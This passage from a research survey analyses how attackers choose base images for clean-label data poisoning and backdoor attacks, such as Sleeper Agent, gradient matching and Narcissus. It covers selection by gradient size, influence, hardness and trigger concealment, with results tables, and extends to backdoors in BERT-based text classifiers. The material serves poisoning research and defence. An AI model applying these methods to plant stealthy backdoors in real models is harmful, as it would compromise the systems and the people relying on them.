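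The negative terms in the sum come from the airplanes, which lower the target's score. An airplane with a score of −4 and an inner product of 3 with the target lowers it by 0.054η per step, so one hard, similar poison outweighs about 18 such airplanes. But the poison also raises the scores of airplanes that resemble the target. If it raises one of their scores to 0, that airplane then lowers the target's score by 1.5η per step, which is more than the poison raises it. A good base therefore has to share features with the target that the other airplanes lack.

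*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) includes this resistance in its formula. For logistic regression, it replaces the plain inner product with f(t)·H⁻¹f(p), where the matrix H measures how strongly the training loss curves in each direction. An example has more influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that hardly affects the other examples. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the residual, the formula greatly overestimated the influence of many training pictures. Without H, every training 7 seemed to help the classifier recognise a test 7, although many hurt. So similar features and a matching label don't guarantee that a picture pushes the target's classification the right way.

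### Why triggers favour hard bases

If the poisons carry a visible trigger, the similarity factor is nearly the same for every base, because the poisons and the triggered test pictures all contain the same pattern. Which bases work best then depends on the residual.

A toy calculation gives a sense of scale. Let the trigger be a single feature with a value of 1 and a weight v that starts at 0. A poison's score is then c + v, where c is the contribution of the frog itself, and each step on the poison adds η σ(−(c + v)) to v. Suppose there are 100 poisons, the victim passes through the data 100 times with η at 0.1, and c stays constant:

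| Frog's own score c | Final trigger weight v | Score of a triggered airplane that starts at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (easy bases) | 3.0 | −1.0, still an airplane |
| 0 (hard bases) | 6.9 | +2.9, a frog |

Real networks also keep learning about the frogs, so c would rise in both cases. But the example shows how the same trigger and the same number of poisons can succeed or fail depending on the bases.

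Turner and colleagues make this argument informally, while *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal account of how features compete. When a network learns one feature faster than the others, the residuals on examples containing it soon become small, leaving too little gradient to learn those examples' other features. For very wide networks with two classes and two interacting features, the paper proves that strengthening the dominant feature weakens the trained network's response to the other.

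The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features deprive rarer ones of gradient. In its experiment, the brightness of cat and dog pictures indicated their class, and the network failed to learn the animals' features properly even though the pictures still contained them all. In a clean-label backdoor that uses frog images, ordinary frog features are frequent and the trigger is rare, so a frog image that lacks those features leaves more of the gradient for the trigger.

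*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning to explain why mislabelled backdoors are so much stronger. Among correctly labelled samples, an unusual frog is the closest thing to an airplane mislabelled as a frog.

The classes that the network confuses a base with also matter. A poison that the network partly classifies as a cat lowers the trigger's weight for "cat", which helps the attack on triggered cats but does little for it on triggered airplanes. An attacker who wants the trigger to work on every class therefore needs bases that the network confuses with many classes. Wu and colleagues found that a patch attack worked better with bases whose misclassifications were spread evenly over several classes, though they don't give this explanation.

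### Why large gradients dominate

For a network that trains every layer, the one-step formula still holds approximately if we replace f(x) with the gradient of the picture's score with respect to all the weights. A poison's loss gradient is then its residual times its score gradient, so hard bases usually have longer loss gradients.

Gradient matching averages these gradients before comparing the result with the attacker's gradient, so the long ones count most. Suppose the score gradients of two poisons both have length 1, but one poison has a score of 0 and the other a score of 4. Their loss gradients then have lengths of 0.5 and 0.018. If the attacker turns the short one exactly in the desired direction and leaves the long one at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between their average and the attacker's gradient is only 0.036. If the attacker turns the long one instead, the similarity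 is 0.999. Changing the pixels of easy bases therefore does little to improve the match, because their loss gradients are short. Souri and colleagues give essentially this reason for poisoning the pictures with the largest gradients.

A large gradient helps the attacker only if they can change the gradient's direction, and it can also affect many other predictions. When Garima and colleagues looked for the training examples that most affected a given prediction, misclassified examples kept appearing, sometimes helping the prediction and sometimes hurting it. The researchers filtered these examples out because their high loss gave them a strong effect on many test examples.

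The importance of residuals is clearest when an attacker wants to do general damage and has no specific target. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents that learn from a fixed record of past actions. The loss is a squared prediction error, so its gradient is again a residual times the gradient of the network's output. In one test with a simulated walking robot, altering randomly chosen records cut the agent's score from 3,718 to 2,129, while altering those with the largest errors cut it to 929. But for one of the four learning algorithms, altering random records did more damage in three of seven settings.

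### What the alteration changes

The calculations so far use the features and score of the finished poison. An attacker choosing bases sees only the unaltered pictures, and altering them can change both.

Feature collision is the extreme case. If the poison's features match the target's exactly, it has the same score as the target, and its inner product with the target is ‖f(t)‖², whichever frog it started as. With a target score of −4, the residual is 0.98 for every base. This explains why Shafahi and colleagues found that any base worked with a frozen extractor. The only difference they report is that higher-resolution bases needed fewer rounds of optimization, presumably because they have more pixels to adjust.

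A perturbation bound prevents many bases from getting that far. For small changes, the most an attacker can add to the inner product is

> ε × Σⱼ | ∂( f(x)·f(t) ) / ∂xⱼ |,

where the sum runs over all pixel values xⱼ of the base. So bases also differ in how much a given change to their pixels can achieve. One frog might start with an inner product of 0.8 and gain only 0.2 within the bound, while another starts at 0.2 and gains 1.8. The second makes the better poison, although a ranking of the unaltered pictures would put it last. Koh and Liang derive a similar measure for the effect of small pixel changes on the target's loss, which includes the resistance of the other training examples.

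An attacker can also alter an easy image to make it hard instead of selecting a hard one. An adversarial change that lowers an easy frog image's score from 4 to 0 makes it as hard as one that started at 0. An attacker who can alter images this strongly should therefore gain less from looking for naturally hard ones.

### Similar bases and shifting features

Adding up the effects of individual bases overstates the combined effect of similar ones. In the earlier example, a base whose score rises from 0 to 4 raises the target's score by 2. Two such bases with nothing in common raise it by 4, but two identical ones raise it by only about 2, because each step on one also raises the score of the other and shrinks its residual. Garima and colleagues describe the same problem with deletion, where removing one of several near-copies from a training set may change nothing even if the copies together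 have a large influence. An attacker who takes the 50 highest-ranked bases may therefore select 50 near-copies of the same unusual frog image.

When every layer trains, the features change, so a base that looks good at one point in training may not at another. Garima and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, then ranked the training pictures by how strongly each affected its own loss. The mislabelled pictures near the top included many deer and frogs early in training, and more trucks later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that measuring influence only at selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

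The single poisoned frog that Shafahi and colleagues added during fine-tuning failed because the network reduced its error on the poison by changing the poison's features. The poison therefore lost its similarity to the target before it could change how the target was classified. A base that already looks somewhat like an airplane should keep its similarity to the target better, for the same reason that overlaying the target on the base helps.

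### What each attack needs from its bases

The argument leads to different predictions for different attacks:

| Attack | Best bases | When the choice should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, frozen extractor | features near the target's, or easy to move there | under a tight perturbation bound |
| Convex and Bullseye Polytope, frozen extractor | features that surround the target as a set | with few poisons and a tight bound |
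| Feature-based attacks, all layers training | varied pictures that really resemble the target | when the attacker can't overlay the target |
| MetaPoison and gradient matching | large gradients that small pixel changes can turn | when the budget covers a small part of the base class |
| Visible trigger | pictures that stay hard, with varied confusions | with a weak trigger and few poisons |
| Hidden trigger, as in Sleeper Agent | large gradients that can match those of triggered pictures | when the budget covers a small part of the base class |

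In the polytope attacks, very hard bases could even work against the attacker, because a frog image that the network never learns to classify as a frog can pull the average score below zero.

Experiments could separate the effects of hardness and similarity by varying one while holding the other constant. With a visible trigger, hard bases should work better than easy ones even if they look nothing like the source class. In a triggerless attack, hard bases that have little in common with the target should do little better than random ones, unless the attacker can alter them enough to make them similar to it. For feature collision with a frozen extractor, loosening the perturbation bound should reduce the advantage of chosen bases over random ones, and eliminate it once every base can reach the target's features.

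## Choosing bases by gradient size, influence or closeness to the target

An attacker can choose bases by scoring and ranking ordinary pictures before altering any of them. Researchers have scored pictures by their estimated influence on the target, the size of their training gradients, and their closeness to the target. The strongest controlled evidence supports gradient size and comes from a trigger attack. A much smaller experiment suggests that the gradient's direction is also a good guide in a triggerless attack.

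### Influence on the target

An influence function estimates how a trained model's loss on one picture would change if another picture counted slightly more in training. Koh and Liang start from weights θ that minimise the average training loss and give one training picture z a small extra weight u. The minimum then moves by about −uH⁻¹∇L(z; θ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Taking the inner product with the gradient of the target's loss gives

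> change in L(t; θ) ≈ −u ∇L(t; θ)·H⁻¹∇L(z; θ).

Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient is −4 on z and 3 on the target, and H is 2. The influence is −3 × (−4) / 2 = 6, so an extra weight of 0.001 on z raises the target's loss by about 0.006. The attacker wants this loss to rise because here it measures the model's error on the target's true label.

To find out what altering z would do, Koh and Liang differentiate once more, with respect to the picture's pixels:

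> −∇L(t; θ)·H⁻¹∇ₓ∇L(z; θ).

The result has one entry per pixel, which gives the direction to move that pixel in and how much a small move would help.

Koh and Liang tried this on the dog and fish photographs that Shafahi and colleagues later used, with the same frozen network. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. For each of these 591 targets, they altered one of the 1,800 training pictures, moving its pixels in the direction expected to help the attack for 100 rounds and retraining the last layer after each round. This changed the prediction for 335 targets, or 57%. Altering two training pictures raised the rate to 77%, and altering ten changed the prediction for all but one target. The altered pictures had to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the originals, so saving one as an ordinary image file would erase the alteration.

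Koh and Liang don't specify how they picked the one picture out of 1,800, but they report that altering ambiguous or mislabelled pictures was effective. In their example, altering a training photograph that contains both a dog and a fish changed the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog. The model gave this picture's label a probability of 77%, the lowest in the training set, and the next lowest was 90%. Its residual was therefore 0.23, more than twice that of any other picture. This fits the argument that poorly fitted bases move the target further, but Koh and Liang did not repeat the attack with randomly chosen pictures, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

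On this task, the choice of base also mattered less than the method of altering it. Feature collision succeeded against every target without a rule for choosing the base. The comparison is slightly uneven because Shafahi and colleagues added a new picture to the training set, while Koh and Liang altered an existing one.

#### Doubts about the estimates

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which is true of a regularised linear classifier but not of a deep network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compares the formula's estimates with the effect of removing a picture and retraining. The two agree well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. Three things cause most of the gap: retraining starts from new weights and reaches a different minimum, the usual calculation adds a damping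 term that keeps the weights near their current values, and researchers often stop training before it converges. Errors in the approximation itself are much smaller.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how an already trained network would respond to losing a picture from its training set if its predictions otherwise had to stay close to their present values. A check by Koh and Liang fits this account. They removed influential pictures from the training set of a small convolutional network and continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. Influence is therefore probably a better guide to choosing bases when the victim fine-tunes a known network than when it trains one from scratch.

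More recent results are mixed. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses fast approximations of influence to compute small edits to training data. It reports that editing 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training data (100 pictures) can be competitive with inserting explicit poison samples. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing influential pictures from the benefit of editing them well. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of language models, notes that Infusion works reliably only on images and that its effects on transformers and language models fade with longer training. *Delta-Influence* finds that leading influence methods often fail to trace a poisoned model's abnormal behaviour to the pictures that caused it. These methods may therefore also miss good bases.

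### Gradient size

Gradient size takes much less computation, because it requires neither H nor a target. In the trigger attack Sleeper Agent, Souri and colleagues train a surrogate on clean data and compute the gradient of each frog picture's training loss with respect to all the weights. They then use the 500 frogs with the largest gradients, a tenth of the class, as bases. The same ranking works for any trigger and any source class.

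Their ablation on CIFAR-10 is the clearest test of a selection rule. With the victims, bound and budget of the main Sleeper Agent experiment, the attacker either kept the surrogate fixed or retrained it while making the poisons:

| Surrogate | Random frogs | Frogs with the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 33.95% | 63.49% |
| Retrained four times | 59.42% | 85.27% |

Selection adds 30 percentage points with a fixed surrogate and 26 with a retrained one. Each rate has an uncertainty of about 5 or 6 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Selection helps nearly as much with retraining as without it, which suggests that the two techniques solve different problems. Selection also takes the attacker less computation. Ranking the frogs takes one gradient calculation per picture, while retraining the surrogate four times takes 160 passes through the data and adds slightly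 less.

The evidence covers only one dataset, one network design and one poison budget. In their ImageNet ablation, Souri and colleagues varied only the retraining. They also plotted how well the poisons' gradients stayed aligned with the attacker's during the victim's training. Alignment was far better with both techniques than with neither, but the plot doesn't separate their contributions.

The version of Sleeper Agent that draws its bases from all ten classes shows that a large gradient is not enough to make a base effective. It uses the 500 pictures with the largest gradients in the training set. On average these gradients must be at least as large as those of the 500 chosen frogs, because the attacker picks from a larger pool. Yet the success rate was only 41.90%, compared with 85.27% for the chosen frogs. It was also below the 59.42% for random frogs under the same retraining, although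 that gap is only about twice its standard error.

The likely reason is the gradient's direction. A truck that the network fits badly has a large gradient, but training on it mainly raises the "truck" score, so the attacker has to turn the gradient towards "frog" while changing each pixel by at most 16 steps. Training on a badly fitted frog already raises the "frog" score.

The rule might work because the frogs with the largest gradients are usually also the hardest to learn, rather than because of gradient size itself. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier trigger attack that used gradient norm, loss and the number of times the network forgets a picture to find hard samples. The ablation may therefore support choosing hard bases as much as choosing bases with large gradients.

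### Closeness to the target

Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to find frogs that look like the target, at least for a deep network, although such frogs seem a natural place to start. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dogs and fish. For an older type that compares pictures pixel by pixel, a training picture's influence fell steadily with its pixel distance from the test picture, but for the deep network the relationship was much weaker. Some of the training pictures that most helped the network to recognise a fish were dogs that looked nothing like the fish.

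#### The report that any base works

Distance in feature space is a more plausible measure, but the best-known observation about it suggests that it doesn't matter when the feature extractor is frozen. Shafahi and colleagues report that any base works in that setting. They say so in the caption of a figure that shows five poisons against five different fish, all made from one photograph of a dog. They give no success rates for different bases, so this was not a controlled test. Still, their attack never failed on this task, so there were no failures that a bad base could have caused.

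Crafting poisons from high-resolution bases may have been faster partly because the pixel penalty β was set lower for larger images. Each backward step therefore pulled a high-resolution base less strongly towards its original pixels.

According to Zhu and colleagues, feature collision succeeds if the finished poison is closer to the target in feature space than to the decision boundary. Any base will do if the attacker can alter it enough to meet this condition. Suppose one frog starts 8 units from the target and another 12, and both poisons will end up 3 units from the boundary. If the perturbation bound lets the attacker move a picture's features by 10 units, the frogs end at distances of 0 and 2 from the target, and both work. If the bound allows only 6 units, they end at 2 and 6, and only the closer frog works.

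Closeness should therefore matter when the bound is tight or the target is hard to reach. The low success rates of feature collision on CIFAR-10 suggest that the attack often faces one of these conditions outside the dog and fish task.

#### Generating bases near the target

An attacker who can't find a frog close enough to the target can generate one. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) use a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise from random pixels in steps. At each step they steer the picture strongly towards what a classifier recognises as a frog and weakly towards a low value of the attacker's objective. For gradient matching, that means a frog whose gradient already points in the direction the attacker wants. They then run the ordinary attack on these generated bases, keep the poisons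 with the lowest loss, and put them into the training set in place of randomly chosen frogs.

With CIFAR-10, the generated bases improved all three main triggerless attacks:

| Attack | Victim and bound | Poisons | Ordinary bases | Generated bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | six-layer network, 32/255 | 200 | 10% | 30% |
| Bullseye Polytope | six-layer network, 32/255 | 200 | 20% | 60% |
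| Gradient matching | ResNet-18, 16/255 | 50 | 20% | 70% |

On ImageNet, with 100 poisons and a bound of 16/255, the success rate of gradient matching rose from 20% to 80%. On CIFAR-10, with 50 poisons, the rate for Sleeper Agent rose from 29% to 48%, even though it already picks bases with large gradients by default. The triggerless rates in the table are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts each, so the improvement for feature collision may amount to two extra successes. The gains for the other two attacks are harder to dismiss as chance.

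The generated pictures also look somewhat like the target. When Souri, Bansal and colleagues generated bases from several classes for the same target, all the bases took on colours similar to the target's. The attacker's objective didn't explicitly require matching colours, but optimising it produced them, which suggests that visible resemblance and a well-aligned gradient tend to occur together.

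Good bases helped more when the attack was allowed to change pixels more. With 50 poisons, their advantage over ordinary bases in gradient matching grew from 10 percentage points at a bound of 8/255 to 40 at 12/255 and 50 at 16/255. A generated frog apparently gives the attacker a better starting point, but the attack still has to change its pixels.

These results don't isolate the effect of the choice of base, for two reasons. First, the attacker makes more poisons than needed and discards the weak ones, a step that might also improve the ordinary attacks, which lack it. Second, the perturbation bound applies only to changes made after the base is generated, so the diffusion model can move a frog towards the target by far more than 16 steps per pixel. Annotators still classified 96.8% of the generated bases correctly, compared with 93% of natural CIFAR-10 pictures.

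### One target, different bases

The most direct comparison for a triggerless attack comes from an undergraduate thesis. Peery (2023), in *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, used gradient matching against a small vision transformer that the victim fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer cuts each picture into square patches before processing it. Peery chose four targets, each with its own base class, and held them fixed while changing the rule for picking bases:

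- The random rule draws pictures from the base class, as gradient matching normally does.
- The pixel-gradient rule picks pictures for which small pixel changes would improve the gradient match fastest.
- The alignment rule picks pictures whose gradients already have the highest cosine similarity to the attacker's gradient.

Two different rules are called gradient selection. Sleeper Agent, by Souri and colleagues, ranks pictures by the size of their gradient with respect to the network's weights. Peery's pixel-gradient rule ranks them by how easily the attacker can turn that gradient in the right direction, which is closer to what gradient matching requires.

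The alignment rule is a simplified influence estimate that leaves out H and the gradients' lengths. In the last layer, a picture's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by the network's errors on each class. For a dog that the attacker wants labelled "frog", the errors are about −1 for frog and +1 for dog. A frog that the network gives a 10% chance of being a dog has errors of −0.1 and +0.1, which point in the same direction. If the network instead gives that 10% to "cat", the cosine between the errors is only 0.5. The rule therefore favours frogs that share features with the target and that the network confuses, even slightly, with the target's class.

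In the main test, the attacker altered 500 pictures but could change only some of the 16 patches in each. Adding up the four targets gives the following numbers of successful attacks:

| Rule for picking bases | 12 patches, bound 32/255 | 12 patches, bound 16/255 | 8 patches, bound 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 of 15 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Pixel gradient | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
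| Alignment | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Choosing bases helped most under the tighter limits, as expected if good bases need less alteration. For one target, a frog meant to be misclassified as a dog, attacks with random bases already succeeded every time, so selection could not raise the success rate.

Peery also ran a harder test with only 50 poisons, one target, and no limit on the patches. The alignment rule succeeded against all three victims, while random bases and the pixel-gradient rule failed against all of them. The average loss on the target, computed with the label the attacker wanted, was 8.65 for random bases, 3.05 for the pixel-gradient rule and 0.20 for the alignment rule. If the loss is standard cross-entropy, these averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.02%, 5% and 82% for that label.

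The twelve attacks in a cell come from only about four sets of bases, because Peery generally trained three victims on each set of poisons. One unlucky random draw could produce three failures at once. Still, both selection rules reduced the attacker's loss in all nine combinations of target and limits where random bases left a measurable loss. The attacker knew the victim's pretrained weights and training procedure, so the surrogate's gradients were unusually reliable.

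### The comparison nobody has run

No published study appears to vary only the bases, keeping the target, classes and victim fixed, across feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Peery's thesis comes closest for a single attack. Souri, Bansal and colleagues cover all three attacks, but they generate different bases for each one and filter the poisons afterwards. Zhu and colleagues keep the same five ships as bases and vary the target.

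Most other experiments vary the base along with everything else. Han and colleagues, for instance, test all three attacks in 20 trials, each with a new pair of base and target. Xu and colleagues find that success also depends heavily on the target and the label the attacker wants. An average over such trials fairly measures an attack's strength, but it can't show how much of the variation comes from the bases. It also can't show whether a frog image that makes a strong poison for gradient matching makes one for feature collision too. This is doubtful because the two attacks need bases with different properties.

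A proper test would pair each of several sets of bases with each of several targets, run all three attacks on every pair, and train several victim networks for each attack. This would take a lot of compute, because distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence takes about 90 independent attempts per group if each attempt is recorded only as a success or a failure. Recording the loss on the target, as Peery did, would give more information per trained network and might make the test feasible.

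## Choosing bases that are hard to learn

Sleeper Agent uses the frog pictures with the largest gradients as bases, and these are usually also the hardest for the network to learn. Several studies of trigger attacks rank pictures directly by how hard they are to learn. On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the base class poisoned, the better ranking rules often raise the attack's success rate by 20 percentage points or more over random selection.

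### Three measures of hardness

An attacker can measure how hard each unaltered picture is to learn, using a surrogate model trained on clean data. The simplest measure is the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the surrogate gives to the picture's label.

The second measure counts forgetting events. Wu and colleagues record one each time the network's prediction for a picture changes from the right class to a wrong one during training. If the predictions for a frog over six epochs are frog, cat, frog, frog, airplane and frog, the frog has two forgetting events. A frog that the network never learns has none, so the count alone ranks it among the easiest. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also uses forgetting events to estimate how much each poison contributes, and combines them with the curvature of the loss surface.

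The third measure is the error norm, EL2N, which Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite introduced in 2021 to find important training examples. It is the length of the vector of prediction errors, usually averaged over several networks early in training:

> EL2N = √( Σ_c (p_c − y_c)² ),
>
> where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

Here are two frogs in a problem with three classes:

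| | Frog | Cat | Airplane | Loss | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy frog | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Hard frog | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 1.07 |

The hard frog's errors are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 1.14, whose square root is 1.07. The easy frog's squared errors add up to only 0.0038.

In a linear last layer, the length of a picture's loss gradient is its error norm times the length of its feature vector. Ranking by EL2N or by gradient size should therefore often pick the same pictures. EL2N and the loss can rank pictures differently, because EL2N also depends on how the network divides probability among the wrong classes. If a network gives a picture of a frog a 20% chance of being a frog, the loss is 1.61 however the other 80% is divided, but EL2N is 1.13 if all of the 80% goes to "cat" and 0.84 if it is spread evenly over nine other classes.

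### Why the network leans on the trigger

When the frog in a poisoned image is hard to recognise, the network has to rely more on the trigger to fit the label. If the frog is easier to recognise, the network can use its features together with the trigger, which *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) calls "entanglement". At test time, the trigger has to work on airplanes, which lack those frog features.

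To test whether harder bases work better, Nguyen and colleagues sorted one CIFAR-10 class by EL2N and made four sets of 500 poisons of increasing difficulty, all with the wave trigger designed by Barni and colleagues. Harder sets produced higher success rates, but the test didn't measure whether the network relied more on the trigger. Turner and colleagues' test with the trigger removed is better evidence that it does, although they made their bases hard through adversarial changes instead of choosing naturally hard ones.

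Another possible reason for the advantage is that the hardest examples in a dataset include some that the annotators mislabelled. If an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of an airplane labelled "frog", the result is a mislabelled poison, and mislabelled poisons are much stronger. An attacker who picks the hardest "frogs" may be collecting the dataset's own errors, which would make the attack less clean-label than it seems.

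### Loss, gradients and forgetting compared

In *Not All Samples Are Born Equal*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to clean-label backdoors. They proposed choosing the pictures with the highest loss, the largest gradients or the most forgetting events. Each of these criteria requires a surrogate model trained on the victim's full dataset.

Wu and colleagues reran the three rules on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, a tenth of the base class. They used a patch, a faint picture blended over the whole image, and two triggers that reduce the number of colour shades:

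| Rule for picking bases | Patch | Overlay | Fewer blue shades | Fewer shades of all colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 53% | 1% | 1% |
| Loss | 53% | 59% | 28% | 48% |
| Gradient size | 53% | 58% | 38% | 53% |
| Forgetting events | 72% | 71% | 74% | 78% |
| Forgetting events, weighted (best version) | 82% | 85% | 83% | 84% |

With every trigger, choosing bases by forgetting events worked better than choosing them by loss or gradient size. The two colour triggers gave the most striking results, failing almost completely on random bases but succeeding about three times in four on often-forgotten ones.

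The last row adds the researchers' own refinement, which gives more weight to unusual mistakes. In the mildest version, forgetting a frog as class m counts for

> 1 − log(1 + n_m) / Σ_k log(1 + n_k),

where n_m is the number of times the network forgot any picture of the base class as m. Suppose the network forgets frogs 900 times as cats and 100 times as ships, and never as anything else. A cat mistake then has a weight of 0.40 and a ship mistake 0.60, so a frog that the network takes for a ship moves up the ranking. Steeper versions replace the logarithm with a faster-growing function. All the versions favour bases that the network confuses with many classes.

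The advantage of the weighting is less certain than the advantage of forgetting events. The table shows only the best of four versions of the weighting for each trigger, and an attacker would have to know in advance which version that was. One version reached only 69% with the patch, slightly less than unweighted forgetting events. The baseline also varies a lot between experiments. In another of the paper's experiments, with the same dataset and budget, the patch on random bases succeeded 20% of the time instead of 37%. Gains of 30 points are too large to dismiss for these reasons, but gains of 5 or 10 points may not be real.

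### Ranking without the other classes

Someone who supplies pictures of only one class can't train a surrogate on the others. Nguyen and colleagues developed two rules for this attacker.

The first uses a public pretrained network g as a feature extractor and looks for pictures unlike the rest of their class. Each picture x gets the score

> s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ( 1 − cos( g(x), g(xᵢ) ) ),

where x₁ to x_k are its k nearest neighbours in the base class. The attacker takes the pictures with the highest scores and needs no training at all. In one CIFAR-10 class the score had a correlation of 0.50 with EL2N, so the two measures overlap only in part. The rule also gives some protection against choosing near-copies, because a picture with many close copies in its class gets a low score when k is small.

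Under the second rule, the attacker trains a surrogate model to distinguish the base class from unrelated images, here from Tiny ImageNet, and chooses the base-class images with the highest loss as bases. The unrelated images can keep their own labels or be grouped into a single class.

With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 victim, both rules did far better than random selection:

| Rule for picking bases | Patch | Overlay | Wave |
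|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45% | 38% | 61% |
| Pretrained network, trained without labels | 92% | 53% | 81% |
| Pretrained network, trained with labels | 92% | 61% | 85% |
| Outside data, many classes | 81% | 57% | 81% |
| Outside data, one class | 81% | 57% | 79% |
| Loss, with access to all classes | 88% | 58% | 81% |

The last row shows Nguyen and colleagues' test of the loss rule from Gao and colleagues. Access to the other nine classes evidently gives the attacker little extra. In the overlay results, the loss rule is slightly ahead of the pretrained network, which reaches 53% at the same budget. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the loss rule doesn't outperform the pretrained network, but their direct comparison lists the network's overlay result as 66%, which their main results give for twice that budget.

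With a patch, the loss rule also added 43 points here but only 15 in Wu and colleagues' experiment, although both studies used the same dataset and number of poisons. Their patches and training settings differed, and a rule's gain in one set-up is a poor guide to its gain in another.

#### Access to a fifth of the class

An attacker may have only part of the base class. Nguyen and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 pictures, a fifth of the class, and a budget of 250 poisons with the wave trigger. The attack succeeded 68.92% of the time with the pretrained rule and 45.27% with random selection. With the whole class to choose from, the rates were 76.35% and 50.28%. The pretrained rule therefore did about 7 points worse when it selected the hardest quarter of the small collection instead of the hardest twentieth of the large one. Part of that loss may be chance, because the random rates also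 differ by 5 points, although a random choice from a random fifth of the class should work as well as a random choice from all of it.

#### Where the rules help less

The gains were smaller on a dataset of traffic signs, which look little like the images used to pretrain the networks. With a tenth of the base class poisoned, the best rule raised the wave trigger's success rate from 48% to 57% and the patch's only from 6% to 11%. Some combinations made the attack less successful. Against a VGG19, choosing bases with outside data from many classes cut the overlay's success rate from 26% to 20% and the wave's from 34% to 29%.

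Bases chosen with one model also help attacks on quite different models. Using a ResNet-50 to choose 500 bases for an attack on a vision transformer raised the patch's success rate from 11% to 47%.

#### Easy bases can ruin a strong trigger

Nguyen and colleagues also applied their ranking to Narcissus, which optimizes its trigger to contain features of the base class. With 25 poisons on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 13% of the time on easy bases, 56% on random ones and 90% on hard ones. The corresponding rates on Tiny ImageNet were 2%, 90% and 96%.

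If the network learned the Narcissus trigger as just another feature of frogs, without competition from the frog itself, easy frogs should have worked well as bases, but they failed. The trigger apparently still needs bases that leave the network something to learn. A random set contains some of these, which may be why random selection does so well on Tiny ImageNet.

The 56% success rate with randomly chosen bases is far below the 97.4% that Zeng and colleagues reported for 25 poisons. Narcissus has produced very different results in three studies. When only 20 or 25 bases are drawn, differences between them may be part of the reason.

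### Choosing bases that hide the trigger

An attacker can also choose bases on which people are less likely to notice the trigger. Wu and colleagues do this by measuring how much the trigger would change each picture. For a black patch, they compare the patch with the pixels it would cover, so a frog picture with a dark corner ranks highly. For a trigger that covers the whole picture, they compare the picture's edges before and after adding the trigger, which favours complicated backgrounds. An attacker who wants the attack to be both strong and hard to notice shortlists hard bases, then keeps the ones that hide the trigger best.

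Choosing hard bases that also hide the trigger lowers the attack's success rate only slightly, if at all. With 500 patched poisons on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 20% for random bases, 70% for hard ones and 67% for bases that were both hard and good at hiding the patch. With the overlay, the rate rose from 71% for hard bases to 75% when they were also chosen to hide the trigger.

Choosing bases only for how well they hide the trigger added just one point to the patch's rate at this budget, but raised it from 34% to 70% at two and a half times the budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that a trigger competes less with the features of the base class when it resembles part of the picture. That should also be true at the smaller budget, so the explanation is incomplete. The large gain may be partly due to randomly chosen baseline samples that happened to perform poorly.

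### Text and graphs

Hardness also works as a guide outside images. Kirci and Gursoy tested it on classifiers of film reviews and hate speech, with triggers such as an inserted sentence, a nonsense word, a Biblical style or a particular sentence structure. A fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, served as the surrogate. For each text in the base class, it gave the probability p of the correct label, and the attacker then used one of three rules:

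- Minimum takes the texts with the lowest p, which the surrogate gets most confidently wrong.
- Above50 takes texts that the surrogate gets right, but with p as close to 0.5 as possible.
- Below50 takes texts that the surrogate gets wrong, again with p close to 0.5.

The experiments covered every combination of four victim models, three datasets and four triggers, with 2% of the training data poisoned. Attacks with randomly selected bases succeeded 42% of the time on average, compared with 68% for Minimum, 55% for Above50 and 53% for Below50. Minimum had the highest success rate in 24 of the 48 combinations and random selection in 8, counting ties for both.

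Those averages probably exaggerate the gain a little. In one random run on film reviews, with two possible labels, the victim's accuracy on clean text was 49.9%, so it had learned nothing and the attack's 0% success rate is not evidence about the bases. Several runs on hate speech had an accuracy of exactly 86.0%, against about 90% for a clean model, and most of these also had success rates of zero. Without the seven combinations where random selection or Minimum produced such a model, the averages are 49% and 69%, a gain of about 21 points instead of 26.

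Choosing hard bases helps little unless the victim resembles the surrogate. Against an LSTM, an older type of network trained from scratch, Minimum succeeded 61% of the time on average and random selection 58%, presumably because different texts are hard for BERT and the LSTM. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. On long film reviews with an inserted sentence, bases chosen using an LSTM succeeded 5% of the time against RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, compared with 86% to 91% for bases chosen using BERT-like models.

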